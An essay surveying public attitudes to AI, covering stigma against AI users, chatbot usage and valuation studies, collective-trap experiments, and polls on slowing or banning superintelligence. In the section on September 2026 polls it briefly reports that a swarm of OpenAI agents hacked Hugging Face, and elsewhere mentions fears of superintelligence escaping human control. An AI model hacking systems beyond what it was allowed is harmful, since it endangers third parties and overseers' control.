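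Unnaturalness, the quality closest to what Kass called repugnance, was one of several that affected whether people found AI acceptable. People could also find an AI unacceptable because they thought it risky or dishonest, even if it did not seem unnatural. Benefits also mattered, which suggests that public judgement of AI as a whole is less absolute than that of its firmest opponents.

People with more experience of AI accepted more of its uses. Objections may fade with familiarity, as Kass feared they would for cloning, or people who object to AI may avoid it. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

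### How people judge those who use AI

*A Costly Co-Pilot?* reports four studies in three countries, in which 1,219 participants compared people who had done a task with AI and people who had done it alone. Participants thought the AI users had worse moral character and deserved their results less, and they were less keen to cooperate with them. These effects were large, and they appear to arise because people who use AI seem not to have made an effort.

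Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll of Duke University found a similar penalty in experiments published in 2025. People expected colleagues to think them lazier and less competent for using AI, and observers did judge AI users that way, even compared with people who got help from other sources. But in a hiring experiment, managers who often used AI themselves did not hold AI use against candidates. The penalty also shrank when AI was clearly useful for the job.

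This stigma is real, but it is a weak basis for a ban. People who copy homework also look lazy, yet nobody concludes that homework answers should be banned. If the stigma depends on what colleagues are used to, it will probably fade as more of them use AI. It might also lead people to hide their AI use instead of stopping.

A researcher who studies the psychology of art wrote in Scientific American that the more people learn about how AI art is made, including the data that developers train the AI on, the less morally comfortable they are with it. So using AI could make people more comfortable with it, while learning how it is made could make them less so.

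Much of the dislike of AI art isn't moral, however. Scientific American's *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist* described a survey in which people complained of impersonal, almost meaningless "slop" but were more open to AI as an artist's tool. Michael White and Rebecca Ponce de Leon ran five experiments with more than 1,500 people to test whether viewers feel less awe at a work when they know AI made it. According to PsyPost's *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works*, they found that AI art produces less empathy than human art, though this doesn't mean that viewers are revolted by it.

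Reactions to AI in religion show a similar contrast. *In God We Trust In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) reports that Catholic.com launched an AI "priest" in 2024 and removed its clerical title within two days after a public backlash. Yet millions of people use chatbots presented as spiritual guides, and some confess their moral failings to them. The AI priest's critics seem to have objected mainly to a machine holding a sacred office.

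### Machines that decide who dies

People also object when a machine makes a decision that someone ought to feel responsible for. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) argues that handing such a decision to a machine with no inner experience "seems like cheating", because the people in charge can escape guilt and regret. Lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, are the extreme case.

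Around the end of 2020, the polling firm Ipsos surveyed people in 28 countries about autonomous weapons for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. It found that 61% opposed using them and 21% supported it. Two-thirds of the opponents, or about 40% of everyone polled, said that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. This is an objection of principle, which more accurate weapons would not answer.

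The campaigners who paid for the poll wanted a ban, and respondents did not have to weigh the principle against any disadvantages of a ban. The political scientist Michael Horowitz tested such trade-offs in experiments with Americans, published in 2016. Support for developing autonomous weapons rose when respondents read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. Respondents also became much more willing to use the weapons if that would protect American troops. American opposition to poison gas weakened in much the same way in 1945.

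Many people can therefore object to killer robots on principle and still accept them under military pressure. The example of poison gas suggests that a ban can survive this, since the United States still did not use gas.

### The technology, its uses or its makers?

Most of the stigma around AI concerns particular uses. Many people object to machines taking human roles in art, love, worship and war, but some other uses draw few objections. A smaller group treats AI in general as a moral issue and avoids it even when it would help them. Some of the stigma falls on people who use AI, mostly because they seem lazy.

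It is harder to say how much of the revulsion is directed at AI companies. Distrust of companies could explain why the same people object to so many uses of AI. But when Scott and colleagues studied opposition to genetically modified food, trust in agricultural companies and similar institutions did not predict support for restrictions once they had controlled for perceived risk and disgust. They also pointed out that people oppose modified crops developed by non-profit groups for poor farmers. These findings may not apply to AI, because AI companies are more visible to their customers than seed companies are, and the complaint that they trained their models on artists' work is about the companies' own conduct.

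The sceptics' premise that AI arouses little revulsion is roughly right for chatbots but wrong for some other uses of AI. It also rests on a contrast with cloning that the evidence only half supports. Far more people condemn human cloning than AI, but May found that only a minority felt disgust at cloning. We have no comparable measurement for AI, so the size of any gap in disgust is uncertain.

A campaign against superintelligence could use only some of this feeling. Someone appalled by AI boyfriends may have no opinion about how much computing power a company uses to train its next model. The moral objection to machines that decide who lives and dies is more relevant, because a superintelligence outside human control could make such decisions for everyone. People can also hold that objection while happily using a chatbot.

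## How much do people want AI, and does using it mean consent?

People who refuse AI on principle are a minority, and many others use it every week. In December 2026 OpenAI told journalists that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). That is about one person in seven worldwide, and roughly one user in twelve pays.

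ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years, while Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. OpenAI had aimed to reach a billion by the end of 2025, as Hess (2026) noted in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, but was about seven months late. Growth then sped up. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with an OpenAI product manager, reported that ChatGPT gained another 200 million users in two months.

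The headlines overstate the growth in subscribers because the 50 million OpenAI reported in February counted only individuals, while the December total includes business accounts. OpenAI also had 9 million paying business users in February, according to the Chinese outlet DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Including them, the number of subscribers rose from about 59 million to just over 100 million, an increase of around 70% in nine months.

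Figures for single countries are older and less consistent. Surveys by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that the share of American adults using generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) rose from 45% in August 2024 to 56% in November 2025. Microsoft, which estimates use from data its software collects, put the share of working-age Americans at about 28% in late 2025, compared with 64% in the United Arab Emirates and 61% in Singapore. Occasional chatbot users may count as users in surveys but barely register in Microsoft's data.

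ChatGPT's users are also getting older. People aged 35 and over now send a larger share of its messages almost everywhere, and in France and the Czech Republic their share rose by more than ten percentage points in a year, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026).

### What people use chatbots for

Consumers mostly ask ChatGPT for everyday help. In OpenAI's October 2026 data, practical advice made up 28.1% of requests and writing about 21%, down from 34% in July 2024 (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Another fifth of messages sought information (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Data*). Coding help, which gets much attention in the industry, made up 4.6%.

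Work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of consumer requests to ChatGPT, according to Rijo's *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026). Total requests are growing fast, so the number of work requests may well have risen. The data also leave out accounts that companies buy for their staff.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often, and for more kinds of task, over time. But many users are still casual. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed 1,908 American users in March 2026 for *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026) and found that 44% used AI regularly, 41% occasionally and 15% rarely. About half used it for work, and a quarter had access to a paid subscription. People who join online survey panels are probably keener on technology than average.

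### AI that arrives without being asked for

People choose to open ChatGPT, but they encounter much other AI without choosing it. Google puts AI-written summaries above many of its search results and said in July 2025 that more than two billion people a month saw them. Most of those people had come to search the web. Apple began switching on its AI features by default on compatible iPhones in early 2025. Counting such people as users shows how far AI has spread, but provides very little evidence of whether they want it.

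Some people have paid for AI without wanting it. Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to household subscriptions for Word and Excel and raised the price. In October 2025 Australia's competition regulator sued the company, alleging that it had hidden a cheaper plan without Copilot from about 2.7 million customers. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds.

At work, the employer usually decides whether people use AI. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced in December 2026 that "dots", assistants that take on continuing tasks without waiting for a prompt, would be on by default for large business customers. Those customers' employees might be counted as users without having chosen to use AI.

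Even so, many employees willingly use the AI they are given. Among people whose employer provides an AI tool, 78% also use it for personal tasks and 44% do so after hours, according to PYMNTS's *The AI You're Given vs. the AI You Chose*. AI that people didn't choose inflates the usage totals, but there is plainly large voluntary demand for chatbots too.

### The price of a month without chatbots

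Most people use chatbots for free, so sales figures are a poor measure of how much they value them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore asked Americans whether they would give up all AI tools for one month for money. Each respondent saw one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers used the share who accepted each amount to estimate how much money users would need to give up AI for the month.

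| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed for one month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median payment needed | about $3 | about $11 |
| American adults using generative AI | 99 million | 115 million |
| Value to all users over a year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The last row is the average multiplied by the number of users and by twelve months. For 2026, that is $124.50 × 115.3 million × 12, or about $172 billion. (The paper gives the 2025 median as $3.40 in some places and $2.27 in others, which makes little difference.)

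Half of American users would give up every chatbot for a month for about $11, less than the $20 price of a standard ChatGPT subscription. The average amount users wanted was far higher, because 12% turned down even $500. That minority would amount to about 14 million American adults if the sample is representative. Regular users wanted far more than infrequent ones.

Nobody paid the respondents or took their chatbots away, so these are stated preferences, and people often misjudge what they would do for real money. A month is also short, and someone who could put off a task for that long might want much more than twelve times the monthly payment to give up AI for a year.

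Demand was still growing in July 2026, but only because there were more users. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* put the total value at $183 billion a year, although the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

### "Our use is our consent"

Sceptics of a ban can appeal to revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they want. More than a billion people choose to use chatbots, most of them could stop tomorrow at no charge, and tens of millions pay. If these people disliked AI as much as some of them tell pollsters, they would presumably use it less. This argument deserves some weight. It would be strange to insist that someone who consults a chatbot ten times a day does not want chatbots, and paying for a subscription is stronger evidence of what people want than complaining to a pollster for free.

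Saying that people consent to AI is a stronger claim than saying that they want it. In an essay for Vox, the journalist Sigal Samuel (2024) rejected the idea that "our use is our consent". She appealed to an old Roman proverb, that what touches all should be decided by all, and applied it to superintelligent AI, nuclear and chemical weapons, and messages meant for aliens.

People who use AI cannot consent on behalf of people who do not. In late 2025, 44% of American adults were not using generative AI. If a superintelligence escaped human control, it would endanger them as much as the heaviest users.

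The proverb is too demanding if taken literally, though. Cars and electricity changed everyone's lives, and no country held a vote on whether to have them. Samuel's examples are all cases where one mistake could harm all of humanity, so her principle is more plausible if it covers only such technologies. Someone who thinks superintelligence is an ordinary product would then reject her conclusion without rejecting the principle.

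Consent also covers only what a person agrees to. An article from the Prindle Institute, a US ethics centre, gives the example of lending someone your car for an errand, which doesn't give them permission to use it for other trips. Similarly, someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe has agreed to OpenAI's terms for a chatbot, but it is a stretch to say that they have also approved of OpenAI's plans for future models, even if their subscription helps pay for them.

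Meg Leta Jones, a professor of communication, told Dazed that consent has to be "specific, informed, freely given, and revocable". Signing up for a chatbot at home meets some of these conditions. The user can close the account, although they cannot leave a job market in which everyone else uses AI. An employee's use of an AI assistant that their company switched on meets fewer conditions.

But sceptics of a ban do not need to show that anyone consented to AI. They predict that people would resist losing it, and people often defend things they never formally agreed to. The objections about consent are good reasons to deny that AI companies have a mandate, but they do not show that this prediction is wrong. It could still be wrong, because people can use a product heavily and yet be glad if it disappeared.

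### How everyone can use something that nobody wants

In a collective trap, each person gains by using a product, yet all would prefer that nobody had it. Suppose a person gains 5 units of benefit from using AI but loses 8 when everyone else uses it, whether or not they use it too.

| | Almost nobody else uses AI | Everyone else uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| This person uses it | 5 | 5 − 8 = −3 |
| This person does not | 0 | −8 |

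In both columns, the person is better off by 5 if they use AI. So everyone uses it and ends at −3, though they would all prefer the 0 they had before AI existed. Anyone who gave it up alone would fall from −3 to −8. Everyone would gain from a universal ban, even though each person would be tempted to break it.

If universal use harmed each person by 3 instead of 8, everyone would end up at +2, and a ban would make them all worse off. But they would behave the same way, because each person would still gain 5 by using AI. Researchers therefore can't use usage data alone to distinguish a trap from a good product. They have to ask people what they would want if everyone stopped together.

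### The experiments on TikTok and Instagram

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, did this for social media with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much each student would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked how much the student would need if the other participants at the same university were also being asked to deactivate, so that some of them would. Finally, they asked about deactivating the accounts of all participants at the university, including the student's. Students could say either how much they would need to be paid for this or how much they would pay to make it happen.

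The researchers gave students a reason to answer honestly. After a student named a price for deactivating, the researchers would draw a random dollar amount and offer it only if the student's answer implied accepting it. A student who exaggerated could miss a deal they would have liked. The results appear in *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief by the same researchers.

| Average value of four weeks' access | TikTok | Instagram |
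|---|---|---|
| To users, if others carry on as before | $55 | $47 |
| To users, if others are also asked to stop | $39 | $37 |
| To users, compared with everyone stopping | −$24 | −$6 |
| To users and non-users together, compared with everyone stopping | −$43 | −$9 |

A minus sign means students would pay to have the app switched off. The average TikTok user wanted $55 to quit the app alone but would have paid $24 for everyone to quit together. Non-users were even keener, and 83% would have paid something to have TikTok switched off on their campus.

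Users who wished that an app were gone most often stayed for fear of missing out, which 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users gave as their main reason. This makes the social media trap a little different from the one in the numbers above. A few enthusiasts join an app because they like it. As it grows, people outside feel increasingly left out, until some join an app that they would rather nobody had. For a mapping app, which people use without caring whether their friends do, only 5% would have preferred a world without it.

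For Instagram the evidence of a trap is weaker. The average user would have paid only $6 to switch it off, and 54% of users did not put a negative value on it. For TikTok, 60% of users valued it negatively in the payment question, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. The payment question covered only a month's break on one campus, and some students may have wanted that without wanting TikTok to disappear. Bursztyn and colleagues also acknowledge that students are not typical social media users.

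### Is AI a trap?

No published study seems to have asked people these questions about AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked only how much a person would need to be paid to give up AI while everyone else kept it, and TikTok also looked valuable when people were asked that question. We therefore can't tell from their $124.50 figure whether AI benefits its users or is a trap for them.

Some people may feel trapped into using AI. *The More Young People Use AI, the More They Hate It* describes young adults who resent AI but feel they have to use it to keep up in a harsh job market. It also describes a 27-year-old art teacher who avoids chatbots entirely and would accept lower pay to keep doing so. A few interviews cannot show how common this is.

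Baumann and Akçay (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, present a mathematical model in which AI is a trap for a different reason. People adopt AI because it helps them individually, but their AI-written work becomes training data for the next generation of AI. Models trained on the output of earlier models can lose accuracy and variety, leaving everyone with worse tools and worse work. This result shows only that such a trap is possible. Whether it exists depends on how much AI-written material gets back into training and whether developers can filter it out.

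AI is probably a trap only for some uses. If every job applicant uses AI to write fifty polished letters, nobody's chances improve and employers have more letters to read. Students graded against one another are in a similar position. But asking a chatbot how to fix a tap doesn't make anyone else worse off, so this use is more like the mapping app. Practical advice and information make up almost half of consumer requests to ChatGPT, and much of that looks harmless to others. So it would be surprising if most users wanted chatbots to disappear, though they might well want schools or employers to agree on limits.

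Only an experiment can settle whether using AI means consenting to it. A university could ask students how much they would need to be paid to give up AI for a term on their own, and how much they would need to be paid, or would themselves pay, if everyone on their course gave it up together. If they would pay for everyone to give it up, their heavy use of AI would be no evidence that they would oppose a ban.

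### Do people want superintelligence?

All these figures are about chatbots. Nobody has measured what people would pay for superintelligence, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since respondents would have to imagine a product that does not exist. Few Americans tell pollsters they want companies to build it soon, but those polls measure opinion about a technology rather than demand for a product.

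The studies of chatbots offer some indirect evidence that consumers are not eager for ever more capable AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did not differ significantly in how much they valued AI, and that people who used several tools did not value it more once other habits were taken into account. From March to July 2026 the value per user slipped, even though companies kept releasing better models. About eleven in twelve weekly ChatGPT users don't pay, although subscribers get more capable models. Most people seem content with a chatbot that is good enough for advice, letters and looking things up, and a ban on superintelligence could let them keep it.

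Demand for new technology is hard to foresee. Few people were asking for a chatbot in 2021. If people came to believe that only superintelligence could cure cancer, many might demand it urgently. So far that claim is a forecast by AI companies and their supporters, and consumers have not had to weigh the hope of a cure against the danger of superintelligence.

### Who would fight a ban hardest?

A ban on chatbots would anger consumers, especially the minority who would refuse $500 to go a month without them. The United States came close to testing this with TikTok, which had about 170 million American users. In March 2024 the app urged users to call Congress to oppose a bill that would ban it unless its Chinese owner sold it. Their calls overwhelmed the switchboards, but the House of Representatives passed the bill by 352 votes to 65 a week later. The law took effect in January 2025, and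 TikTok shut down in the United States for less than a day. President Trump then repeatedly delayed enforcement, and new owners took over most of the American business a year after the law took effect.

The law passed despite users' anger, but that anger may have helped to stop the ban. TikTok also had the support of rich investors and a president who thought it had won him young voters, so nobody can say how much the users mattered. Judging by the students in the experiments, many users might have been happy to lose TikTok if everyone else lost it too.

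Companies and investors look like much stronger opponents of a ban on superintelligence alone than consumers do, because they have invested in the expectation that AI will become far more capable. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres over four years, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate of only $14.2 billion for worldwide consumer revenue from generative AI in 2025. Investors must expect much more revenue than today's subscriptions bring in, mainly from businesses that would use AI to do work they now pay people for. A ban would put much of that expected profit at risk. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a campaign group that began with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws.

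The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a small group with a lot to lose usually lobbies harder than a large one in which each member has little at stake. The median AI user has little at stake, since they would accept $11 to give up chatbots for a month.

Firms that only buy AI may be less determined to resist limits on it. A company that adopts AI to keep up with competitors gains little once they have all adopted it, and it might accept a limit that bound them all equally. Its demand for AI could then resemble a student's demand for TikTok. This complicates the argument from Barnett and his colleagues at Mechanize that competition makes automation unstoppable. Competition explains why no firm would stop alone, but not why every firm would resist stopping together. Firms that expect real savings on wages would still have good reason to resist.

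Armies spend far less on these companies' AI than investors do. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. But spending is a poor measure of how hard a government would resist a ban, because a government might fear a rival's superintelligence more than it wants its own. Such a government would refuse to stop alone but might welcome a ban it could verify. A government that expected to win the race would have reason to oppose any ban.

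## What do polls say the public wants done about AI?

Pollsters have asked people about AI directly, which is useful because heavy use of chatbots doesn't show whether they would accept a ban on superintelligence. At least six pollsters surveyed Americans around September 2026, during a run of alarming news. In July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, hacked the company Hugging Face, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). In September a researcher left Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on American AI companies to slow down together.

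### The September polls

The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. It draws its panel at random from the population, which usually gives a more representative sample than recruiting volunteers online. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly. The figure was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

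Quinnipiac University in Connecticut polled 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September for *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The poll found that 73% were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. It also found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed this.

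Neither organisation campaigns about AI, although the Associated Press has licensed part of its news archive to OpenAI.

Quinnipiac then asked what American AI companies should do about the pace of development. Given four options, 47% of respondents said the companies should slow down, and 30% said they should "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or gave no answer.

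Politico and CBS News had both published polls earlier in the month. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported that 48% of the more than 2,000 adults Politico surveyed agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify an outright pause. CBS News (2026), in *Will AI harm humans?*, summarised its poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though CBS also found optimism about scientific advances.

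The table adds an older poll by YouGov (2026) for *The Economist*, which came before the summer's alarming news.

| Poll | Fieldwork in 2026 | People | Answers on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 29 May to 1 June | US adults | 65% too quickly, 22% about right, 1% too slowly |
| Politico | September | Over 2,000 US adults | 48% for a pause |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24 to 27 September | 1,202 US adults | 47% slow down, 30% stop until safety can be evaluated |
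| AP-NORC | 24 to 28 September | 2,140 US adults | 64% too quickly, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |

YouGov's 65% and AP-NORC's 64% are almost identical, so the September news probably did not create the belief that AI is moving too fast. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a lower figure, half of the voters in a September survey, while TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* gave a higher one, 71%, from another YouGov poll for *The Economist*.

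### Slowing down or stopping

In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% favoured slowing AI development and 30% favoured stopping it altogether. Claims Journal carried a Bloomberg report that added the two together and said nearly eight in ten wanted to slow or stop it. A sceptic could instead report that only 30% want to stop.

It is reasonable to add the two groups to show that most Americans want AI companies to go slower. But the total overstates support for a ban, because most of the 77% chose an answer that would let companies continue. The word "altogether" also exaggerates what the 30% chose, which was to stop until someone could evaluate safety.

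Politico found 48% support for a pause, 18 points more than Quinnipiac found for stopping. The answer options may explain much of the gap. The main alternative to a pause that Landymore mentions was to continue building powerful AI because of its potential benefits, so people who only wanted companies to slow down may have picked the pause. They could also have taken "pause" to mean something shorter than "stop".

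Gallup's cloning question is about morality, whereas the AI polls are mostly about speed and safety. People who want companies to wait for a safety test presumably accept that AI might pass it, so their opposition depends on AI's consequences. Some of the 30% may object to powerful AI whatever the tests find, but the question didn't include that option.

### Polls on superintelligence

Fewer pollsters have asked about superintelligence by name, and organisations that worry about advanced AI paid for several of the surveys.

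The oldest of these polls is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, run by the Sentience Institute, a non-profit that studies how people treat animals and digital minds. In 2023, 63% of the Americans surveyed supported banning AI smarter than humans, and 69% supported banning sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel.

In January 2025 ControlAI, Miotti's campaign group, commissioned YouGov to poll 2,344 British adults. The poll found that 60% would outlaw the development of AI smarter than humans, and 87% wanted a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them.

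*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the communications firm Bryson Gillette, describes 2,000 interviews with American adults between 29 September and 5 October. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, commissioned the survey. The institute reported that 64% thought companies should not develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never develop it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation.

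A year later Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters, and this time published the results itself. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which the survey defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. The survey also found that 61% thought humans would have little or no control over it. Bryson Gillette sells advice on public affairs, so it benefits from attention to its research, and it had already worked for one side of the debate.

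| Survey | People | Position | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, 2023 | US adults | Ban AI smarter than humans | 63% |
| ControlAI and YouGov, January 2025 | British adults | Outlaw AI smarter than humans | 60% |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | US adults | Do not develop superhuman AI until proven safe, or ever | 64% |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | US registered voters | Oppose companies building superintelligent AI | 58% |

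The four results are similar even though the questions differ, so the sponsors' wording is unlikely to account entirely for this level of opposition. But the positions in the last column differ. The Future of Life Institute's 64% combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it once it is proven safe, and Quinnipiac's 77% combines support for slowing with support for stopping. Voters can also oppose a company's plan without wanting a law against it, just as many people oppose a new supermarket without wanting to ban supermarkets.

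Sponsors can also influence results without asking anything dishonest, because they choose the questions and decide which answers to publicize. It is therefore useful to look for similar findings from pollsters with less at stake, and there are plenty on regulation, as opposed to a ban. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March and found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, which study AI and data, found that 72% of people would be more comfortable with AI if laws regulated it, up from 62% about two years earlier.

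### Agreeing with both sides

People tend to agree with statements that an interviewer reads to them. In an American experiment from the 1970s, the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked some people whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60% did. They asked others whether they agreed that social conditions were more to blame, and about 57% did.

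Surveys on AI show signs of the same problem. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) asked Americans about several possible effects of using AI in science and technology.

| Using AI in science and technology will... | At least somewhat agree |
|---|---|
| have harmful unintended outcomes | 69.5% |
| have valuable unintended outcomes | 51.7% |
| cross boundaries that should not be crossed | 59.4% |
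| allow humanity to push beyond its current limits | 65.9% |
| make life better for the average person | 45.4% |
| make life worse for the average person | 34.9% |

If everyone answered both of the first two statements, at least 21% agreed with both, since 69.5 + 51.7 − 100 = 21.2. Someone can consistently agree with both, because a technology can have good and bad surprises. But a campaigner could report that most people are hopeful, or that most are fearful, by publishing only one of the results.

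Six in ten Americans agreed with the statement about boundaries, which comes closer to moral revulsion than almost anything else in these polls. The result would be stronger evidence if they had been choosing between opposing statements. But more people expected AI to improve the average person's life than to make it worse.

The AIMS survey measured support for its bans by how far people agreed with them, so its 63% may be somewhat too high. Asking about a "ban" could also pull the figure down. In 1940, pollsters asked some Americans whether the country should forbid public speeches against democracy, and 54% said yes. When they asked others whether the country should allow such speeches, 75% said no. Forbidding something and not allowing it have the same effect, but people are more reluctant to "forbid". A poll on whether governments should allow companies to build superintelligence might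 therefore find more opposition than a poll on whether to ban it.

Early polls on pausing AI development produced different estimates of public support. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. YouGov asked Americans about this in several ways and found 58% to 61% in favour. Rethink Priorities, a research group, used its own wording and estimated support at 51%, with 25% opposed.

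Poll results on extinction vary far more. Quinnipiac found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned about human survival, and Politico found that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. But Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that only 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. That poll ended in early June, before the summer's news, but wording probably explains most of the difference. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten has good reason to be concerned and could call the chance moderate, but would not call extinction likely.

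### Safety compared with what?

A policy looks more popular when the poll question doesn't mention its drawbacks. Demand Progress' *Instead of Listening to Americans* reports a poll in which 79% of voters wanted AI companies to prove their systems safe before release, but only 57% wanted more government oversight if it meant slower progress. Demand Progress campaigns against the power of large technology companies, so it had no obvious reason to prefer the lower figure.

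The prospect of slower development may not explain the whole drop. Quinnipiac's question also mentioned slower development, and 86% still favoured independent safety standards, but it did not mention government oversight. Some Americans may want someone to check AI companies but distrust the government to do it.

Competition with China is the cost that opponents of a ban mention most often, and its apparent importance depends heavily on the question.

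- Claims Journal reported that 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought it important to stay ahead of China in AI.
- In the same poll, 81% thought safety more important than staying at the forefront of AI innovation and 14% put innovation first, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).
- Slightly fewer than half of AP-NORC's respondents thought competing with China should be a very or extremely important priority for the government, compared with about eight in ten for keeping AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).
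- Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, described a Fox News poll that made voters choose. Eight in ten preferred careful development to manage risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries such as China.

The first two results imply that at least half of Americans want both to stay ahead of China and to put safety before innovation (69 + 81 − 100 = 50). The Fox News question comes closest to making people choose between these aims, and respondents chose caution by a wide margin. But "careful" is an attractive word, and the question did not specify that careful development would let China take the lead, so a voter could choose caution believing that the United States would stay ahead anyway.

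A treaty might avoid the problem by slowing both countries. But voters split 51% to 49% when Fox News asked in May 2026 about coordinating with other countries on AI. A ban on superintelligence would depend on such coordination, which has much weaker support than safety, which large majorities favor.

People also change their answers when a pollster offers a milder policy. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report on a June 2026 poll of American voters by the AI Policy Institute, which advocates stronger regulation, found that support for a ban on new data centres fell from 57% to 38% when voters could choose safety standards for AI instead. A third of the ban's apparent support therefore came from people who preferred another policy once they had the choice. Mandatory safety and security standards, which the institute itself wants, beat every alternative it tested against them. Support for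 banning superintelligence might shrink in the same way, although a ban on data centres would also affect ordinary AI products.

### Adding arguments

Polls taken before a political campaign can't show how opinion would hold up once opponents started advertising. A better test is to give an argument to a randomly chosen group of respondents and compare their answers with everyone else's. Few researchers seem to have tested arguments about a ban on superintelligence this way, but some have tested related arguments.

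Horowitz's experiments on autonomous weapons showed that the argument that rivals are building something can sway people. There is no obvious reason it wouldn't also work for superintelligence, though voters might react differently to a weapon they believed could kill its owner.

Arguments about jobs may have less effect on policy than campaigners hope. In three survey experiments, Baobao Zhang, a political scientist, told American workers how automation threatened their jobs. They came to believe the threat was real, but their views on welfare, immigration and trade barely changed. Zhang did not ask about restricting the technology itself, so the information could have had more effect on support for slowing AI.

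The evidence on medicine is less direct. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, about two-thirds of Americans wanted AI to play at least a small role in developing new medicines. Opponents of a ban would surely cite this result, and supporters would reply that drug research does not require superintelligence. Which argument would persuade more people is unknown.

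University of Maryland (2025), a questionnaire on AI from the university's Program for Public Consultation, first gives people a short briefing that mentions both new capacities and the concern that AI might cause harm by accident or through misuse. The programme usually lets people weigh arguments for and against each proposal before they decide. In a 2024 survey that used this method, about eight in ten voters supported government testing of some AI systems before companies could use them. Support for regulation therefore does not seem to depend on people hearing only one side, but there is no similar result for a ban.

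### Opinions about something unfamiliar

People often give an opinion on a subject they know nothing about. Around 1980 George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about repealing the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. About a third offered an opinion.

Poll answers about superintelligence can easily be guesses of this kind, because few people have had reason to think about it. In October 2025 YouGov polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) reported that 61% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. The headline also describes a majority in that poll, so some people must have thought both outcomes likely. They might have imagined humans using an ordinary AI to cause a catastrophe, or they might not have compared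 their answers.

People who think AI will never surpass humans can support a ban on superintelligence without expecting to give anything up. Their support might weaken if superintelligence began to look achievable and useful, or it might grow because the danger would look more real.

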